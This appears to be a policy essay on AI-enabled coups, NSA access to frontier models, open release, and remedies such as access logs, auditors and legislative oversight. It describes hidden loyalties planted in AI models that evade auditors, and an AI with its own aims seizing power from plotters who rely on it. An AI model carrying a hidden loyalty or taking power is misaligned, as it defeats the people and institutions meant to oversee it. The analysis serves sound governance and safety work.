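### The argument about AI-enabled coups

A developer that withholds a capability from the public usually still has it, and so do some of its leaders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group could use such an advantage to seize a country, even an established democracy. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

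1. Rulers depend on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or warn the public.
2. AI could replace many of those people once it surpasses the best human experts at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations a second. A human brain performs the equivalent of somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. If AI uses computing power as efficiently as a brain, dividing one by the other gives between a million and ten billion AI workers.
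3. Only one or a few organisations may have the best AI. Rising costs could drive out smaller developers, and a government could merge the rest for security reasons. The first developer to automate AI research might also pull far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would then produce three years' worth of progress in four months.
4. Within those organisations, a few leaders could get exclusive access. Companies will probably restrict dangerous capabilities even among their staff, but a chief executive or head of state could demand an exemption. Once AI does the research, fewer employees will need the strongest models, so fewer will know what those models can do.
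5. The leaders could use this advantage to take power. They could hack military robots, develop weapons in secret or use better propaganda and legal advice to dismantle checks on their power. They might not need a large force if everyone else stays out of the fight. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

Davidson and colleagues also worry about AI that openly obeys one leader and AI with a hidden loyalty. Exclusive access makes both easier. For example, a chief executive whose AI is much better at research than anyone else's could use it to create a hidden loyalty that outside auditors can't detect.

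Davidson and colleagues still favour a form of vetted access, in which developers share hacking capabilities first with the people who secure critical systems and only later more widely. They would have several parties monitor this work so that nobody secretly exploits a flaw instead of fixing it. They would also exclude AI company executives and the staff who do a model's final training from the first group, because they are best placed to insert a hidden loyalty. Their main fear is a capability that only one person or group can use, and a programme with hundreds of independent members makes that less likely. But the programme's rules restrain its customers and may not bind the developer's own leaders.

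### How convincing the argument is

The prediction that one developer will pull far ahead has not come true so far, as competitors caught up with Mythos Preview within months. But Davidson and colleagues expect a big lead only after AI automates AI research, when a four-month lag could amount to years of progress. The short gaps between developers are therefore reassuring about today's models but don't refute the forecast.

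Several routes to a coup also depend on fully autonomous weapons that replace large numbers of soldiers, and no country has such an army. The historical examples come largely from states with weak institutions, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that coups have been rare in mature democracies. The coup by 60 soldiers in Dahomey is therefore weak evidence of how the United States or France would respond to an attempt.

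Nearly everybody would lose from a takeover, including other officials, rival companies and most of the plotters' own colleagues, so they would have strong reasons to resist if they noticed in time. This is why secrecy about capabilities matters so much to the argument. If legislators and competitors know what a model can do, they can prepare, but they might not discover a hidden capability until somebody uses it.

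A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who relied on AI to seize power would make it very easy for a system with its own aims to take that power instead. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but an overconfident one could go ahead and leave everybody worse off.

Estimates of the likelihood are guesses, because no historical record can test them. The notes to *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Davidson, put it at about 10% over 30 years. Spread evenly, that would be roughly 0.35% a year, but if the argument is right, the risk is lower now and will rise as AI improves. Even a much lower risk could justify precautions, because a ruler with loyal AI workers might be almost impossible to remove.

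Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Rose Hadshar, one of the three researchers who made the coup argument, warned in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025 that gradual changes could leave a small elite in effective control. Such changes are harder to prevent than a coup because each step can look like ordinary politics or business.

### The NSA's interest in every model

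In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." According to Defense One, he didn't say which companies were involved or whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Access could mean using a company's service, running a copy on a government system or using a model to test the security of classified networks.

Having many suppliers is not itself a sign of danger. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces use several AI developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's model can't affect all their systems. Many others also have access to the models the NSA uses. How the agency uses them and who can check that use matter more.

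*NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expected AI to speed up tasks that take days or weeks. This could help analysts catch foreign hackers sooner. But a shortage of analysts also limits how much a spy agency can do with the data it holds. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often have legal powers they can't fully use because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour could remove that limit without any new law or public debate.

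Kosiba promised that people would always check that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law. That is a useful safeguard, but these reviewers would work for the agency and have far more material to review. None of this reporting suggests that the NSA has used the models against Americans.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest similar to the developers'. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which carries out military cyber operations. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, he has set up a joint task force to bring commercial models onto the most secret networks. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director also decides which models count as dangerous enough for early government testing. Rudd therefore judges the models, may see them early and commands people who want to use them.

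Developers can't refuse the label, even if they decline to hand over a model. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, could provide a second opinion. It has agreements with five large developers, some of which supply versions with weaker guardrails, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. But *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, cites reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test results. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models over the following months, but if the reports are right, outsiders would learn less than before about the American models that the government itself uses.

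### Whether open release would be a better check

Zuckerberg and other supporters of openness would answer these concerns by giving everybody the same model. That would end a company's power to choose who gets it, and a newspaper or opposition party could learn what the model can do without asking permission.

People with the same model don't have the same power. The NSA also has secret data, huge computing resources and legal authority to spy, all of which a citizen with a downloaded model lacks. A criminal needs much less to attack a hospital that hasn't installed its updates. Releasing a strong hacking model could therefore help attackers immediately while doing little to restrain an intelligence agency.

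How widely to share access depends on the capability. Davidson and colleagues would usually share strategic advice widely, since it has many harmless uses and a monopoly on it would help someone trying to seize power. They would restrict weapons research but have several public bodies oversee it. For hacking, they favour a gradual release that starts with defenders. Setting access separately for each capability seems better than opening or closing everything, though it is hard to do with a general model that has all these abilities.

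Open models can still limit how long an advantage lasts, and foreign countries that adopt them could become less dependent on access lists. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the White House excluded open-weight models from its voluntary testing programme on the same day that the official, Sean Cairncross, promoted American open models abroad. The programme would therefore not have checked how much those models help attackers.

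### How to limit the power that access gives

| Remedy | Companies that favour some customers | Gaps between countries | A takeover at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Strong, if a newcomer can meet them | Useful only if foreign applicants can qualify | Weak, because leaders don't apply |
| Access for rival institutions | Strong, if it includes competitors | Strong, if countries can share access | Probably the strongest |
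| Independent logs | Can reveal favouritism | Weak | Good against long preparations, poor against one sudden act |
| Time limits | Strong | Helpful, but late | Weak if the leader can renew them |
| Oversight of government users | None | May restrain offensive use | Strong if the overseers can stop the work |

Anthropic's October rules already give applicants for its lower tiers more information than Glasswing's founding list did. A public list of members would make favouritism easier to spot, but it would also help attackers choose whose accounts to steal. Justin Beals of the security start-up Strike Graph told SiliconANGLE that admitted organisations become valuable targets and that "opacity is not a security strategy". A reasonable compromise is to publish how many members come from each country and industry, and show the names to an independent auditor.

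A developer can also ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently challenge a plan. The letter doesn't rule out later action. Singh suggests using one to limit how long members have exclusive access, what information they share and whether they may use the model to improve their products. The department issued such letters quickly to medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic.

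A time limit on the first partners' exclusive access could require a developer to admit any qualified competitor after three months, for example, while still keeping the public out. This would shorten the partners' commercial lead without giving attackers the model before maintainers have fixed the worst flaws.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to guard against abuse of power by sharing dangerous capabilities with auditors and more than one branch of government, and by telling legislators from all major parties about them. An auditor who can run the model can check whether officials are exaggerating its dangers or hiding what it can do. The added security risk would be modest. At the hijacking rate assumed in the earlier example, 0.1% a year, 100 additional accounts would mean about one stolen account every ten years. Countries without an AI industry could pool their access through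 a regional agency, much as EU members can benefit from ENISA's access. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind, but it still runs its own access programme.

Logs should cover the developer's executives and be controlled by someone they can't dismiss. Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing access to unfiltered models only through a monitored connection, or requiring several people to approve their use. They note that reviewing logs afterwards helps only when a plotter needs many harmful answers, since the review would come too late if a single answer were enough.

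For government users, the log has to stay on classified networks, so the reviewer needs a security clearance and a duty to report to someone outside the agency. A court or a legislative committee that includes opposition members could do this. Neither is useful unless it can suspend an agency's access when it finds abuse.

Contracts between developers and governments are a weaker safeguard than they seemed in 2025. Davidson and colleagues expected usage terms to last because a government can't rewrite them alone. The Defense Department has since blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on two such terms, and an appeals court allowed one version of the penalty. Important limits on officials' use of AI therefore need to be in law, so that a supplier doesn't have to defend them by itself.
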